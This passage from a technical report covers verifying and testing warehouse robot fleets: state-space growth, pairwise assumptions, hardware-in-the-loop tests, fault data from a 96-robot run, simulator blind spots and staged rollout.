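Suppose the warehouse floor has 500 locations and a robot can face four ways in each, so each robot has 2,000 states. Two robots have 4 million joint states. A computer that checks a billion states a second would take 8 seconds to check every joint state of three robots, about four and a half hours for four, and a year for five. Fifty robots have about 10¹⁶⁵ joint states. Including speeds, battery levels and messages in transit would add many more. Real tools don't list every state, but Garg and colleagues still say that verifying a whole team as one large system is generally intractable.

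A 2023 survey lists two further difficulties in verifying robot teams. Robots join and leave a team, so a proof for 50 robots may not apply to 49. Messages can also arrive late or not at all, which methods for single robots usually don't account for. Learned controllers are even harder to verify. According to the survey, tools for checking neural networks generally could not handle networks with more than a few hundred neurons, or the graph-based networks common in team control. These limits may have changed since, but they are a reason to verify the small program that checks each plan instead of the learned model that proposes it.

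Engineers make the problem manageable with assumptions, and each can fail on a real floor.

| Assumption | What it saves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| All robots are identical | One proof covers every pair | A heavy load halves a robot's braking |
| Only nearby robots affect each other | Distant pairs need no check | A shared controller links every robot |
| Safety is a rule about pairs | Larger groups need no check | Three robots block one another |
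| Messages arrive within a known time | The model needs only a limited range of delays | The network goes down |
| Robots sense positions accurately | The proof can use true positions | The map origin is wrong |

Under the first three assumptions, 4 million states are enough for a team of any size. Mehmood and colleagues' proof for Simplex on every robot works this way and covers any number of robots, provided the fallback controller always has a permitted command.

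The three-robot ring described earlier shows that a pairwise proof can miss a deadlock. The three robots together are stuck, but if any one is removed, the other two can drive on, so all three pairs would pass a deadlock check. Garg and colleagues list conflicts among more than two robots as an open problem for such methods. They also cite research in which robots completed more tasks under a controller that accounted for the whole team than under one that accounted only for pairs, because the pairwise rules were stricter than necessary.

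For a fleet manager, the second assumption needs the most care. Two robots at opposite ends of the building can't collide, but one late report can delay the planner, which delays the orders to both. Engineers can split the proof in two. One part shows that the robots are safe as long as every order meets certain rules and expires on time. The other shows that the checking program never lets through an order that breaks those rules. Neither part has to describe all 50 robots and the planner at once. Engineers can then use the fault-injection tests to try to break the assumptions that connect the two parts.

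### Tests with real hardware

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, some real equipment runs together with a simulation of the rest. The warehouse's operator could connect the real server and access points to five real robots and 45 simulated ones. The fleet manager would have to answer all 50 streams of reports on time. Before anyone buys more robots, engineers could add simulated ones to find the fleet size at which orders start to arrive late.

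Testing on real equipment can reveal rare computer and network delays that a simulator's designer may not expect. In the 96-robot run, 83% of the operations that returned actions from the cloud took between 200 and 250 milliseconds, and fewer than 1% took more than a second. These times include waiting for data and computation as well as the network. A simulator that used only the typical delay would leave out the slow operations, which are the most likely to endanger a moving robot.

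That run used physical robots throughout, so it goes beyond a hardware-in-the-loop test. It also shows the kinds of faults that a planned test campaign might omit. Computer and network problems caused 19 of the 30 faults, and defects in the robots' hardware caused nine. The other two occurred because robots were not ready, for example because they were switched off. After 23 of the faults, the robot went back to work, typically within 12 seconds of the fault ending. Robots 44 to 47 did not return before the run ended.

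The faults made little difference to the fleet as a whole. In the ten minutes after a typical fault event, the robots completed 99% as many attempts as in the ten minutes before, and the figure was at least 88% in all 14 events that allowed a comparison. This is good evidence that local restarts keep a fleet productive. But operators watched over the robots' safety throughout, and the results don't include how close robots came to people or where they stopped, so a warehouse would have to measure those itself.

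### When the simulator shares the controller's mistakes

A simulator is most misleading when it uses the same description of the world as the controller. Suppose engineers build the warehouse simulator from the fleet manager's map, whose origin is 2 metres too far east. The simulated walls and walkway shift with the map, so the simulated robots drive between them correctly, and running the simulation for longer would not reveal the error.

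A simulator can also miss a planner's error when both make the same wrong assumption about physics. If both assume that robots brake at 2 metres per second squared, every simulated robot moving at 2 metres per second stops within 1 metre. On a wet patch where the wheels achieve only half that deceleration, a real robot needs 2 metres. Learned simulators carry a similar risk. Nguyen and colleagues note that world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions, help both to plan behaviour and to evaluate policies. If one world model does both jobs, an error that produces a bad plan may also cause that plan to pass evaluation.

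Zhao and colleagues say that rigorous methods for measuring a simulator's accuracy and converting it into a level of risk are still lacking. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), a study of an industrial four-legged robot, also reports that the gap between simulated and real performance complicates testing. An operator can still build the simulated floor from a separate survey and take braking distances from tests instead of from the planner's settings. The operator can also vary friction, delay and sensor noise at random, as Yao and colleagues suggest for their own drone simulations.

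The most useful check on the simulator is to run the same fault in it and on the floor. Suppose the simulator predicts that robots 17 and 23 stop 0.8 metres apart after a false position report, and the camera measures 0.3 metres. The simulator overestimates the gap by half a metre, and engineers should not rely on any simulated run in which robots pass within half a metre of each other until they have found the reason. Finding such a mismatch can prevent a lot of wasted simulation, but agreement on a few faults doesn't prove that the simulator is right about others.

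### Releasing in stages

Staged deployment, described earlier for learned models, also provides evidence while a failure can do only limited harm. Salako and Muhammad describe *confidence bootstrapping*, a method Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving vehicles. It bases each stage on a cautious estimate of the chance that the system will run for a limited period without failing. Safe operation raises that estimate, which then justifies a larger stage.

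A calculation shows why the period has to be limited. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, then after *T* hours without a failure, the chance of getting through the next *t* hours without one is *T*/(*T* + *t*). After 1,000 hours, this is 91% for the next 100 hours but only 50% for the next 1,000. The starting assumption is pessimistic because engineers usually have test results as well, but a record without failures is always better evidence about the near future than about the distant future.

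Each new version of the shared controller needs its own evidence, because more training can make a robot worse. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots supplied data to improve the model they shared. Training with 96 robots raised success at packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%, but with only eight robots, the new model did worse than the one it replaced at both this task and assembling a stool. With 16 robots, sending out updates five times as often lowered success at packaging from 86.7% to 75.0%.

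The final figures come from 120 trials per task, split between two robots that had supplied no training data. A 98.3% success rate means two failures in 120 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.5% to 6%. If trials on the same robot had a correlation of 0.05, the 120 trials would give only about as much information as 30 independent ones. The trials can support a claim that the robots usually complete the task, but not that they rarely hurt anyone. The study also did not release its models in stages, so it can't show how well a staged release limits the harm from a bad model.

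Like a joint policy, a new fleet manager can't take over one robot at a time. After a trial in the background, the smallest possible rollout stage is usually one site, or one walled-off section with its own server. A company with a single warehouse therefore collects one controller-hour per hour, however many robots it owns, so it will depend more on fault injection than a company with 30 warehouses.
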